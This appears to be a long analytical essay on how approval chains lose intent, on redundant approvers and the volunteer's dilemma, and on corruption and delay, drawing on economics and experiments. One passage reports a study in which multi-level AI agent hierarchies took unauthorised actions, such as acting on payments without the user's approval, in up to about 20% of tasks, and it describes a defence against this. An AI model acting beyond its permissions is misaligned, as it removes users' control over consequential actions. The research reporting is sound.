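Even if Calvo and Wellisz were right, unpredictable checks would work only on people who know what their superiors want and would rather not do it. The department head who believes that research must wait will refuse research requests whether or not she expects an inspection. An inspector could discover the misunderstanding only by knowing what the chief executive originally said.

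Longer hierarchies can also be less efficient even when every message arrives intact. *Organizational diseconomies of scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) attributes this to private information. Subordinates who know more than their superiors can use that knowledge to get a better deal for themselves. A superior can recover part of that gain by paying them less than the full value of what they add, but this distorts their incentives and reduces the firm's output. How inefficient the firm is depends on the length of the hierarchy. The cost of running the hierarchy limits the firm's size, so Williamson's conclusion about size does not depend on garbled messages alone.

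Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson and argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable. They simulated a single link between a boss and an honest, obedient subordinate. The boss gives orders and asks for information, and each message loses a little of its content on the way. Because the boss knows slightly less after each exchange, her next questions are slightly worse, and so are the answers. In eight of ten runs of 100 decision periods, control suddenly collapsed and did not recover. It also collapsed in the other two when they ran longer.

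The result depends heavily on the assumption that poor questions produce disproportionately poor answers. In an earlier version, answer quality was proportional to question quality, and control varied but never collapsed. The authors thought this unrealistic and adopted the new assumption, citing Bartlett and later memory experiments in support. They acknowledge that the model is a gross simplification and proves nothing, but it describes a plausible vicious circle in which a principal who has lost touch no longer knows what to ask.

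### Results travel better than methods

In *The transmission of control through organizational hierarchy*, Ouchi (1978) drew on 2,363 questionnaires covering 215 departments. He distinguished behaviour control, in which a manager sets procedures and watches whether subordinates follow them, from output control, in which the manager measures what they produce.

Behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, so the way a senior manager supervised her subordinates was a poor guide to how they supervised theirs. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Ouchi argued that behaviour control varied because managers supervise in whatever way suits the work, which differs between levels.

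In a chain of approvals, "spend no more than $2.4 million" is output control and "question every supplier's estimate" is behaviour control. Ouchi's findings suggest that the spending limit is much more likely to reach the bottom of the chain. A chief executive could therefore firmly control how much each department spends but have very little control over how carefully anyone reads a request.

His data do not provide a value for *a*, because they measure consistency between levels rather than whether intent survives. If a chief executive wants each manager to supervise in her own way, inconsistency is not a loss. A department can also meet a target without serving its purpose, for example by spending exactly $2.4 million on the wrong things.

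Researchers have recently begun to apply the same ideas to chains of AI agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a version of Williamson's formula with an assumed loss of 3% of the principal's intent at each handoff. At that rate, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%.

In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when AI supervisors pass work down to AI workers. They wrote 600 ordinary office tasks, each with some actions that required the user's explicit approval. In one, the agents had to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments, but were not allowed to issue any until the user approved. The tasks contained no malicious instructions, and the agents had tools for both the permitted and the forbidden actions.

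With one level of supervisors, the agents took unauthorised actions in 2.7% of tasks. With three levels, they did so in 19.8%, while the share of tasks in which they completed all the required work rose by only 4.6 percentage points. A single agent with the same tasks and tools took unauthorised actions in at most 1% of tasks. The handoffs preserved the goal much better than the limits on how to pursue it, which resembles the pattern Ouchi found among people.

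The losses also grew faster than the simple formula predicts. If every level had an independent 2.7% chance of failure, three levels would produce unauthorised actions in about 8% of tasks. But the taller hierarchies also had more agents and handoffs, and Xu and colleagues warn against attributing the whole effect to depth. They also tested a defence that compares each pending action with the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions with every model they tried, but lowered the task completion rate by 1.6 percentage points overall. This supports the idea that losses need not compound when someone can consult the original request.

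How much is lost can also depend on what the agents are told to preserve. In an earlier experiment, 15 language-model agents retold a message in turn and were told to be as accurate as possible. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) removed that instruction, and the message lost its meaning significantly faster.

### Small shifts in the same direction

Williamson's formula measures how much intent is lost, but not whether decisions have become more lenient or stricter than the standard set at the top. A lenient approver and a strict one may partly cancel each other out.

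Suppose the company scores every request out of 100, and the board wants managers to approve only those that score at least 70. The board's standard passes down through four levels of management, and each level lowers it by 5 points, to 65, 60, 55 and finally 50. The standard has drifted 20 points in total, although no manager moved it by more than 5. Requests that score between 50 and 69 now get through as false approvals.

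Now suppose that each level is equally likely to relax the standard by 5 points or tighten it by 5, independently of the others. The four levels have 16 equally likely combinations of shifts. In six of them the shifts cancel, in eight the final standard is 10 points too high or too low, and in two it is 20 points off. The typical drift, measured as a standard deviation, is 5 × √4, or 10 points.

These figures are illustrative, not measurements of how approvers behave. Total drift grows in proportion to the number of levels when the shifts are in the same direction, and typically with the square root of that number when they are independent and centred on zero. With sixteen levels of 5 points each, the drift would be 80 points if the shifts were in the same direction and typically 20 if they were independent. Real managers probably fall somewhere in between. If the shifts are centred on zero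 but have a correlation of 0.5, the typical drift over four levels is about 16 points.

The difference also affects whether anyone notices the drift. When managers' shifts are independent, some departments end up too strict and others too lenient, and a chief executive who compares them will notice a problem. If all the managers lean the same way, every department may have drifted to 50, so the departments look alike and only a comparison with the board's original standard would reveal the problem.

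Managers might be biased in the same direction because they have the same incentives. If a larger department brings status and pay, everyone who runs one has a reason to relax the standard. Selection may have a similar effect. Downs observed that bureaus use recruitment, indoctrination and ideology to give their members similar goals, because this makes a bureau easier and cheaper to run. This may bring officials closer to what the people at the top want, but any bias the officials share will no longer cancel out. Something similar may apply to AI approvers with similar training, since *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) found that texts passed between language models can drift towards particular characteristics.

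An organisation could try to cancel the shifts by mixing people with opposing biases, such as department heads who want to grow and a finance director who has to keep total spending down. This would depend on the biases being about the same size, and the managers most likely to know whether they are would be the biased ones.

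## Do approvers check less when others also sign?

An approver who knows exactly what the people at the top of the chain want still has to decide how closely to read each request. Reading takes time, and under serial approval she knows that others will sign too. If each approver leaves the reading to someone else, four people can sign a request that none of them has opened.

Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review* describes a similar problem at a university. Its author, a former head of department, noticed that proposals sometimes still contained glaring errors after a series of offices had reviewed them. Everyone seemed to have assumed that someone else would read the proposal carefully, and the author thought a single reviewer would have done better. This was one person's impression, and the author adds that it did not happen often. But game theorists have a model in which the same thing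 happens even when every reviewer behaves sensibly.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a group in which everyone benefits if at least one member does a burdensome job. Each member would rather somebody else did it, but they all lose if nobody does. In a chain of approvals, that job is reading the request. Diekmann connected the dilemma to "diffusion of responsibility", a term the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané used in 1968 for how bystanders behave in an emergency.

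Suppose checking a request takes *c* = $500 worth of an approver's time. A request is bad with probability *q* = 10%, and if a bad one is approved, each approver loses *L* = $20,000. Anyone who checks a bad request recognises it and refuses it, which stops it for good.

A lone approver always checks, because checking costs *c* = $500 and the expected loss from not checking is *qL*, or $2,000. The result depends on the ratio *k* = *c*/(*qL*), which is 0.25 here.

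If there are several approvers and none can see whether the others have checked, each would want to check if nobody else ever did. But if one of them always checked, the rest could save $500 each by never checking. When all the approvers behave alike, the only stable outcome is for each to check some of the time.

Let *s* be the probability that an approver skips the check. If there are *n* approvers, one who skips loses only when the request is bad and the other *n* − 1 have skipped it too, so her expected loss is *qL* × *s*ⁿ⁻¹. If she checks, she pays *c*. She is willing to do either only if the two costs are equal:

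*c* = *qL* × *s*ⁿ⁻¹, which gives *s* = *k*^(1/(*n* − 1)).

A bad request gets through if all *n* approvers skip it, and the probability of that is

*s*ⁿ = *k*^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

With two approvers, each skips checking a quarter of the requests, and both skip about 6%. The last column of the table shows the results if the approvers split the $20,000 loss equally instead of each bearing all of it.

| Approvers | Chance that each one checks, if each bears the full loss | Bad requests that nobody checks, if each bears the full loss | Bad requests that nobody checks, if they divide the loss |
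|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% | 65% |
| 4 | 37% | 16% | 100% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 100% |

If each approver bears the full loss, the share of bad requests that nobody checks keeps rising with the number of approvers but never passes *k*, or 25%. The company also pays for more checking than it would with one approver. Two or three approvers make 1.5 checks per request on average, and five make slightly fewer. Because they cannot coordinate, sometimes several people read the same request and sometimes nobody does. The approvers gain nothing from having colleagues, because each expects to lose $500 per request, the same as if she always checked. Diekmann also found that the players get very little from this equilibrium.

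Dividing the loss among approvers makes each much less willing to check, because every extra signer reduces what the others have at stake. With four approvers, each bears $5,000 of the loss from a bad approval. Since one request in ten is bad, each approver's expected loss from skipping a check is $500, which is what the check costs. She therefore gains nothing by checking, even if she is certain that nobody else will. Strøm similarly argued that a sole political overseer has more reason to make the effort than one of several.

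In a real chain, people usually sign in order, so later approvers know that others have already had a chance to refuse. Suppose the department head in the example catches 80% of bad requests. Out of 100 requests, she refuses eight of the ten bad ones and passes 92 to the division head, including two bad ones. His expected loss from signing a request unread is about $435, less than the $500 it would cost him to check, so signing unread makes sense if he is right about the department head. But if everyone above him reasons the same way, only the department head will check the requests, and she misses 20% of the bad ones.

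### Relying on one person

The game also has equilibria in which one known person always checks and the rest never do. With five approvers there are five, one for each possible checker. They are far better for the company, because only one person checks each request and no bad requests get through.

Approvers all need to expect the same person to check. If the department head and the finance director each think the other reads the requests, neither does. The company could solve this by naming the checker, but if the arrangement develops by habit, the wrong person may end up checking. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, found that the player who volunteers in the long run need not be the one with the lowest cost of volunteering. A chief executive could therefore end up as the only careful reader, even though her time is the most expensive.

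*On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) shows that when the same people interact repeatedly, sufficiently patient players can sustain any number of volunteers, from one to the whole group, if they respond to a breach by ending their cooperation. This may not help approvers much, because they would need to notice when a colleague had stopped reading, and they can't tell that from a signature. The result also assumes that volunteers split the burden, but two approvers who read the same long plan each spend the full time on it.

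Approvers may have reason not to refuse a request even after they have read it. Weesie and Franzen give a committee member's decision to veto as an example of a volunteer's dilemma. The member who objects may annoy the applicant and delay the meeting, while colleagues who privately agree benefit without the trouble. The theory predicts that each member is more likely to speak up if the objectors can share this burden, though still less likely in a larger group. Several approvers in a company could therefore notice the same fault and each wait for another to mention it.

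In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017), laboratory participants volunteered less often in larger groups, as the equilibrium model predicts. But outcomes with no volunteer became rarer as groups grew, although the model predicts the opposite. The researchers could explain this by adding some random variation in people's choices to the model.

Small departures from the equilibrium make a big difference in a large group. With ten approvers and the same costs as before, each would check about 14% of requests, and 21% of bad requests would go unchecked. If curiosity or habit raised each person's rate to 30%, that share would fall to about 3%. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that people somewhat dislike not knowing the odds. In her model, adding people to a small group may make a volunteer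 less likely, but large groups always produce one because some of their members always volunteer. Most approval chains are small, so the result for large groups may not apply to them.

### Skimming, and overseers with different aims

An approver can also skim a request instead of reading all of it or none of it. In *Redundancy and Reliability*, Cheng (2005) models a team in which each member chooses how likely she is to miss an error. Lowering that chance takes more effort. Each member makes less effort as the team grows, but whether the team misses more errors overall depends on how quickly the effort needed rises as members take more care.

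Suppose each reading of a file takes the same time and halves the chance of missing a fault. A lone reviewer who finds it worth reading the file four times will miss one fault in 16. In Cheng's model, two reviewers would then read it twice each, and four would read it once each. Together they would still miss one fault in 16, so adding reviewers divides the work without improving the result. A larger team catches more faults if each further halving takes longer than the last, and fewer if it takes less time.

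Resource requests are probably closer to the case where more reviewers help. An arithmetic error in a plan for 400 processors shows up quickly, but checking whether the job needs 400 could take a day. But Cheng assumes that reviewers miss faults independently, and several people who skim the same plan may all miss the same subtle one.

Approvers may also have different aims from each other and from the people at the top. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models a political principal who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies have their own preferences and choose their own policies or levels of effort, so giving the task to another agency can change what the first one does. Earlier theories took the agencies' behaviour as given, which made a second agency look like a simple backup.

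He found that redundancy can help a principal whose agencies do not share her goals, but it helps less if even one agency's views are fairly close to hers. Several agencies can also do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. The principal may not need redundancy if she can take the task away from an agency that disappoints her.

For a chief executive, this suggests that a second approver is most useful when she trusts neither approver very much. If the department head already shares her goals and reads carefully, a finance director's signature may add little, and it gives the department head a reason to check less carefully. If the department head mainly wants a bigger department, the second signature could be worth having even if the finance director is sometimes careless. This extends Ting's argument beyond his results, because his model concerns agencies that do the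 work rather than people who approve it.

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models two legislative committees that oversee the same agency and both value its project. Either can pay for an audit, and both learn what it finds. Even when the committees agree, they can audit too little, because each ignores the benefit to the other when deciding whether an audit is worth its cost.

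Gailmard shows that better auditing tools can leave the overseers worse off. Suppose a division head and a finance director each gain $1,000 if somebody discovers a padded request, and an audit costs $200. If an audit works 70% of the time, a second audit raises the chance of discovery from 70% to 91%. The second audit is worth $210 to the person who makes it, so both audit. Now suppose a better tool works 73% of the time. A second audit then raises the chance of discovery by 19.7 percentage points, which is worth only $197, so one of them can stop. The chance of discovery falls from 91% to 73%, and their combined net gain falls from $1,420 to $1,260.

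This happens only within a narrow range of costs, and a much better tool would leave both better off. In Gailmard's model, the committees also sometimes do enough auditing. An overseer may gain personally from an audit, such as through good publicity for exposing waste, which gives her a reason to do one even when others might. Approvers inside a company seldom get much publicity for refusing a request.

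### Inspecting after someone else

Experiments on quality control come closer to showing what happens to attention. In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards. About half worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking boards that an industrial robot had already inspected, and saw a red mark around each fault it had found.

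The pictures were blurred except for a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board participants looked at and for how long. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, but it missed five faults in the last quarter. People working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30.

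Yet the two groups uncovered about the same area of each board, spent about the same time on it and reported similar effort. Both also said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who worked after the robot still looked over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite earlier work in which pilots looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode. If approvers behave like this, a company could not detect the problem by recording who opened a file or how long it stayed open.

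The evidence for the drop in attention is modest. The study was small, and its reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test; a two-sided test would not be significant at the usual 5% level. The second check was still useful. The robot marked 91 of the 96 faults, so it and an average participant would together have found about 98%, provided the participant left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 80%. Because of reduced attention, the pair missed roughly one extra fault in 96, which matters little in a factory unless that fault is dangerous.

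Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no mistakes, she checked less often over time and missed more of the remaining defects than people who worked alone. This setup is closer to an approval chain because she could decide whether to check at all and had learned from experience that her colleague was reliable.

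Onnasch and Panayotidis, whose work the same article summarises, found no such drop. Their participants worked alone, with another person or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. They performed about equally well in all three conditions, although those working with a robot tended to report less effort. Filling bags is not much like approving requests, because a colleague's earlier work on the bags gives you no reason to think yours is unnecessary, and a half-filled bag is easy to see.

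Approvers have less evidence to judge by than the inspectors in any of these experiments. An inspector can see whether a circuit board is scratched, but approvers have to judge whether a research team deserves more processors, and they may never find out whether they were right. That should make it easier for them to rely on someone else. On the other hand, a manager may take more interest in a $400,000 request than a student takes in her three-hundredth circuit board.

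### Two officials and one bribe

Approvers can also read a request carefully and grant it for a bad reason. Many anti-corruption guidelines recommend the four-eyes rule, which requires at least two people to handle a piece of business, on the theory that a briber would have to corrupt both. Lambsdorff's *Preventing Corruption by Promoting Trust* uses the rule as one of six examples in discussing anti-corruption measures that critics consider costly, ineffective or even counterproductive.

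*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) tested the four-eyes principle in a bribery experiment with 192 participants. In each of ten rounds, a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could keep the bribe and do nothing in return, or spend 4 units on a favour that gave the briber 16 and cost the public 24. The public was either four other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders.

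In some sessions, two officials made these decisions together. If they disagreed, they learned each other's choice and tried again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they never agreed, the choice less favourable to corruption took effect, so each official had a veto.

Bribers got their favour 25% of the time from a single official. When two officials both had to agree, bribers succeeded 47% of the time if each official received the full bribe, and 42% if the two had to split it. If the two had decided independently, each willing 25% of the time, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time. Schickora also analysed the messages and concluded that arguments about profit crowded out concern for the public.

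The pairs were not necessarily less honest, because a bribe also counted as failed when a single official took it and did nothing. In any one round, that was the official's most profitable choice. Over ten rounds with the same people, however, keeping the bargain brought in more bribes, and Schickora thinks pairs were better at working this out. His experiment is therefore good evidence that a veto does not guarantee independent judgement, but weaker evidence that a second official makes the first more corrupt.

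A later experiment applied the four-eyes rule to bribers, so that two people had to agree to offer a bribe. The rule made no difference when participants played once, but led to lower bribes when they played repeatedly. Two people deciding together can evidently either restrain or encourage each other, depending on the setting. *Similarity increases collaborative cheating* (Irlenbusch, Mussweiler and colleagues, 2020) links cheating of this kind to how alike the partners are, so who decides together may matter too.

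The bribery game resembles a resource request only when the approvers stand to gain. A department head and a division head might both run larger operations if a doubtful project goes ahead, and they can discuss it before signing. A finance director whose pay and status do not depend on the project differs from Schickora's second official, who shared in the bribe.

Even without a bribe, approvers can also gain from leniency by winning the goodwill of the people below them. Karg, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave participants a task on which they could report their results honestly or cheat for money, and assigned each a leader who could check the report. Participants saw leaders who checked less often as more moral, trustworthy and competent, and trusted them with more money in a later game. Lenient leaders had this advantage when the cheating was collaborative, but not when the participant cheated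 at the leader's expense.

The company, rather than the department head, usually pays for a padded request for processors. If she questions the team's estimate, she spends her own time and perhaps loses some of its goodwill, while the savings go mostly to other people. That time and goodwill belong in *c*, along with the time it takes to read the file. The more likely it seems that someone further up will question the estimate, the less reason she has to do it herself.

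## When does another signature catch more bad requests?

If every approver reads each request as carefully as she would if nobody else were signing, an extra approver should catch some bad requests that the others missed. She will catch more if her mistakes differ from theirs, but she will also refuse some requests that deserved approval.

### All must approve, or any one may

Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of arranging people who sometimes misjudge projects. In a hierarchy, a project goes to the second bureau only if the first accepts it, and both must accept it. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, and either can accept it. Sah and Stiglitz were mainly comparing economies run by bureaucracies with economies run by markets, but thought the analysis also applied inside large corporations. Serial approval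 is a hierarchy in their sense. A company is partly a polyarchy if a team whose department head refuses a request can take it to a central research fund.

If each approver accepts a given project with probability *p*, a hierarchy of two accepts it with probability *p*². A polyarchy of two accepts it with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, because the second approver sees it only if the first refuses. The polyarchy therefore accepts more good projects and more bad ones.

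Suppose an approver passes 90% of good requests and 30% of bad ones. The last row of the table shows a committee, which *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added to the comparison.

| Arrangement | Good requests approved | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 90% | 30% |
| Two, both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Two, either may approve | 99% | 51% |
| Three, all must approve | 73% | 2.7% |
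| Three, any one may approve | 99.9% | 66% |
| Three, at least two must approve | 97% | 22% |

With two approvers, a hierarchy and a polyarchy differ only on requests that get one yes and one no, which the hierarchy refuses and the polyarchy approves. If 10 of every 100 requests are bad, an average of 16.2 good requests and 4.2 bad ones will get this split vote. The hierarchy is therefore better only if a bad approval costs the company more than about 3.9 times what a good one brings in. If half the requests were bad, the split votes would include 9 good requests and 21 bad ones, and the hierarchy would be better unless good projects were worth much more than bad ones cost.

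When reading requests also costs money, a bad approval must cost even more to justify a second signature. Suppose a good approval is worth $10,000 and each reading costs $500. Out of 100 requests, the first approver passes 84 to the second, who spends $42,000 reading them. The second approver stops 2.1 bad requests and 8.1 good ones, so the signature pays for itself only if a bad approval costs more than about $59,000. A third signature would stop only 0.6 more bad requests and would pay for itself only if a bad approval cost more than about $174,000. Sah and Stiglitz conclude more generally that the best number of levels in a hierarchy falls when evaluation costs more or when the pool of projects is better.

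The two-out-of-three committee approves more good requests and rejects more bad ones than a lone approver. No hierarchy or polyarchy in the table does both. However, all three committee members read every request, while the three-level hierarchy needs about 2.6 readings per request because it rejects some early. Sah and Stiglitz find that higher evaluation costs favour hierarchies over committees, although a committee can decide faster because its members read at the same time. They also find that a committee should require more votes in favour when the pool of projects is worse.

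### Approvers who know about each other

An approver's strictness may depend on the arrangement, even if she reads just as carefully. In the 1985 paper, Sah and Stiglitz let each approver see an imperfect estimate of a project's value and choose the minimum estimate she would accept. They found that approvers in a polyarchy set a higher minimum, because nobody will recheck what they accept and another firm has already turned down some of the projects they receive. In a hierarchy, each approver can be more lenient because the other must also agree.

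Choosing the standards can reverse the earlier ranking. With fixed standards, a worse pool of projects favours the hierarchy. But in the example that Sah and Stiglitz solve with chosen standards, the polyarchy does better when fewer than half the projects are good. To guard against bad projects, the approvers become strict and refuse many good ones, which makes a second chance for those good projects worthwhile.

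In the same example, a second signature adds nothing when good projects are scarce enough. The best two-level hierarchy then has one bureau lenient enough to accept every good project and another strict enough to refuse every bad one. The lenient bureau's signature is redundant because the strict bureau alone would select exactly the same projects.

The example suggests that a company can't predict how much a new approver will add by measuring how strict the existing ones are today, because they may become less strict once she arrives. It doesn't justify abolishing second signatures, since it ignores evaluation costs and assumes a particular pattern of errors.

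### When the mistakes coincide

The 2.7% in the table also depends on Sah and Stiglitz's assumption, stated in a footnote, that each approver's judgement is independent of the others'. Under that assumption, the second approver is no more likely to pass a bad request when the first one has.

A shared error is a mistake that several approvers make on the same request for the same reason. They might all rely on one spreadsheet in which the requesting team accidentally counted its processors twice. Or they might have learned how to judge projects from the same department or, if they are language models, from much of the same text.

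Suppose that on half of all requests the three approvers return one common verdict, which is as likely to be wrong as a single approver's. On the other half they judge independently. They then approve

½ × 30% + ½ × 2.7% ≈ 16%

of the bad requests, six times what independence predicts. They approve about 81% of the good ones instead of 73%. If they always agreed, three signatures would have the same effect as one, with 30% of bad requests and 90% of good ones getting through.

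| Signatures required | Bad approved, independent | Bad approved, common verdict on half | Good approved, independent | Good approved, common verdict on half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 9% | 19.5% | 81% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 16% | 73% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 59% | 75% |
| 10 | almost none | 15% | 35% | 62% |

If the signers share a single verdict on half the requests, at least 15% of bad requests will be approved, however many signatures are required. Going from three signatures to ten stops hardly any more bad requests but refuses almost a fifth of the good ones.

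Common verdicts also help the company by sparing some good requests. In this example they halve both the bad requests and the good ones that a second signature stops, so the ratio between the two stays the same. But the second approver still has to read 84 requests, so with the earlier costs, her signature pays for itself only if a bad approval costs more than about $79,000, up from $59,000. The bigger danger is that the chief executive believes the 2.7% figure and lets riskier requests into the system because three people will check them.

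Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, mentions a theorem by Moore and Shannon that a system of unreliable parts can be completely reliable if it has enough parts in the right arrangement. Sah thinks this has limited relevance to organisations because perfect reliability would take an infinite number of parts, at infinite cost. Shared errors are another obstacle, because the theorem assumes that the parts fail independently. In the example above, even an infinitely large committee with the best voting rule would approve 15% of bad requests and refuse 5% of good ones.

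### Measuring dependence

A company can measure the problem by comparing how often the second approver passes bad requests in general with how often she passes those the first approver has already passed. In the example, she passes 30% of bad requests in general. The first approver also passes 30%, and 19.5% get past both, so the second rate is 19.5/30, or 65%. The two rates would be equal if the approvers were independent, and the second would be 100% if they always made the same mistakes. Here the gap is half as big as it could be, since (65 − 30)/(100 − 30) = 0.5, which matches the half of requests on which they return a common verdict.

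How often the approvers agree is a much poorer guide. When nine requests in ten are good, two independent approvers with these error rates agree about 80% of the time, because both usually approve good requests. If they share a verdict on half the requests and decide the rest independently, they agree about 90% of the time, so someone who looked only at agreement could easily miss the difference.

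The company also can't get the figures for this comparison from an ordinary chain, because the second approver sees only what the first has passed. She passes 65% of the bad requests that reach her, so her superiors might conclude that she is careless, yet she would catch 70% of bad requests if she saw all of them. Replacing her with someone equally competent who makes different mistakes could cut the bad requests that get past her by more than half, while replacing her with a slightly better reader from the same background might change very little. To find out which kind of replacement it needs, the company would have to give both approvers the same sample of requests, including some that the first would refuse, and know from another source which were bad.

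Approvers can make the same mistakes even when they have nothing in common, because some bad requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose half the bad requests are well disguised and half are crude, and each approver passes 55% of the disguised ones and 5% of the crude ones. Each passes 30% overall, as before. Two approvers who never communicate would both pass about 15% of bad requests instead of 9%, and the second would pass 51% of the bad requests that the first had passed. Replacing one of them with a person from another department would not help if that person found the same requests hard to recognise.

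Another signature helps more if the new approver finds different bad requests hard to spot. Sah and Stiglitz observe that organisations often evaluate a project first on technical grounds, then on financial grounds, and finally on strategic and political grounds. Suppose half the bad requests have a technical fault and half a financial one. An engineer passes 10% of the technical faults and 50% of the financial ones, and an accountant does the reverse, so each passes 30% of bad requests overall. If their errors are independent within each type of fault, only 5% of bad requests get past both, compared with 9% for two independent approvers who each pass 30% of both types. A second signature is most useful when the second approver knows something the first doesn't, even if she is no better at judging requests overall.

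### Seventy clearances

The best-known example of the drawbacks of many vetoes comes from public administration. In *Implementation* (1973), the political scientists Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky studied how a US federal agency, the Economic Development Administration, tried to create jobs in Oakland, California. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the case, the pair blamed the project's troubles mainly on "the complexity of joint action". Many participants had to agree, and the agreements then had to last.

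According to Contemporary Thinkers' summary of the book *Implementation*, a programme needs a clearance at each of a series of decision points, any of which can be fatal, so its chance of success falls sharply as the number of clearances rises, even if conditions are close to ideal. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 clearances in Oakland. If each had an independent 99% chance of success, the whole programme would have had slightly less than an even chance. At 95% each, its chance would have been below 3%, and at 90%, less than one in a thousand.

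This is the same multiplication as in Williamson's formula, applied to a request going up the hierarchy instead of an intention going down. A company can have the same problem with far fewer than 70 approvers. If each approver passes 90% of good requests, seven independent signatures will stop more than half of them. This can happen without anyone being obstructive, because different approvers may have stopped different requests, each over a sensible doubt.

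But federal programmes often do go ahead, so the arithmetic or its inputs must be wrong. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the result depends on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special kind of implementation.

Independence is again a doubtful assumption. If seven approvers share a single verdict on half of all requests, 69% of good requests get all seven signatures, compared with 48% if they always judge independently. A shared error is dangerous when it lets a bad request through, but a shared correct view of a programme can make it possible to get anything done. Alexander likewise thought successful implementation might require organisations to depend on one another.

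In practice, a refusal is also seldom final. An applicant can answer the objection, ask again, or offer to combine the request with one that the approver wants. If each of the seven approvers gave every refused request a fresh second reading, 93% of good requests and fewer than 1% of bad ones would get through. That is far better than a single approver manages, but it assumes that the second reading is independent of the first. An approver who misunderstood a proposal the first time may well misunderstand it again, and a persistent applicant may succeed because the approver is tired of hearing from him. Treating every refusal as final therefore exaggerates how many good requests a long chain blocks, but applicants and approvers spend time on every repeated attempt.

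### An approver who causes the loss

In these models, approvers want what the organisation wants and only make mistakes about how to get it. Sah and Stiglitz explicitly assume in their 1988 paper that members have the same values but different judgements. A trial in Pakistan tested what happens when the person who approves spending may not share the organisation's goals.

In *The allocation of authority in organizations*, Bandiera, Khan and colleagues (2021) worked with the government of Punjab and a sample of 600 procurement officers in 26 districts. These officers buy supplies for public offices, and an accounts official must normally approve the paperwork before the government pays. The official is there to catch waste and fraud, but can also delay a purchase or keep asking for more documents.

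The researchers randomly gave some officers more autonomy. Those officers received cash they could spend without prior approval, and for other purchases, the accounts official could demand only the documents on a fixed list. A second group could earn bonuses for getting good value, a third had both autonomy and bonuses, and the rest continued as before.

Autonomy alone, which weakened the accounts officials' control, lowered prices by 9% without reducing the quality of what the officers bought. This suggests that the officials had not mainly been preventing waste. Prices fell more where the accounts official tended to hold back approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect overall, but they lowered prices where the official did not cause such delays.

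The officers' time records showed a similar division. Officers with more autonomy spent more time on purchasing, but this led to lower prices only where the accounts official had been causing delays, possibly because suppliers charge more when they don't know when they will be paid. An officer also has little reason to look for a bargain if somebody else can block it. Where approvals came promptly, the officer's own effort seems to have mattered more, which would explain why bonuses helped there.

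By Strøm's test, at least part of the 9% was agency loss, since the provincial government would presumably have preferred to buy the same goods for less. This loss arose at the approval step, which was supposed to protect the government from careless or dishonest buyers. Approvers are agents too, so an organisation that adds one to reduce the loss from its buyers may lose more through the approver than it saves. Better judgement would not necessarily have prevented this, because an official could approve every good purchase and refuse every bad one but wait until June to do so. That official would have a perfect score in the tables above, which don't measure delay.

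The evidence is stronger for the average effect than for its cause. The researchers assigned autonomy at random, but not the speed of officials' approvals, so districts with slow approvals may have differed in other ways, such as having worse suppliers. The treatment also combined ready cash with fewer documents, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A buyer of routine supplies has less opportunity to make an expensive mistake than a manager choosing between research projects.

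VoxDev's *Autonomy*, an article about the trial, argues that approval before payment probably does more harm than good in many places, and recommends more autonomy with rigorous audits afterwards. An auditor who checks a purchase afterwards can still find an inflated price but cannot delay the delivery. The article also warns that the effects could change over time. More autonomy might attract dishonest people to purchasing jobs, while accounts jobs with less power over purchases might attract more honest applicants.

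## What can a senior approver know about a request from below?

Even an approver who answers promptly and shares the organisation's goals may have no good grounds for refusing a request, because almost everything she knows about it came from the people who want it approved. Finding out more for herself could take weeks.

### The right to decide and the knowledge to decide

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A superior with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things, the superior usually does better by agreeing, and the subordinate then has the real authority. Aghion and Tirole observe that this can happen at several levels at once. Shareholders have limited control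 over the board, which top executives may dominate, and those executives "often rubber-stamp the divisions' projects".

Suppose a department head in the invented company can start one new research project if the division head agrees. There are many candidates, and most would lose money. One would earn the company $100,000, and one would do the most for the department head's career. There is a 70% chance that these are the same project. If they are not, the one that is best for her career earns the company nothing. If she studies the candidates, she has an 80% chance of learning what each is worth. The division head has less time to study them, so his chance is 25%.

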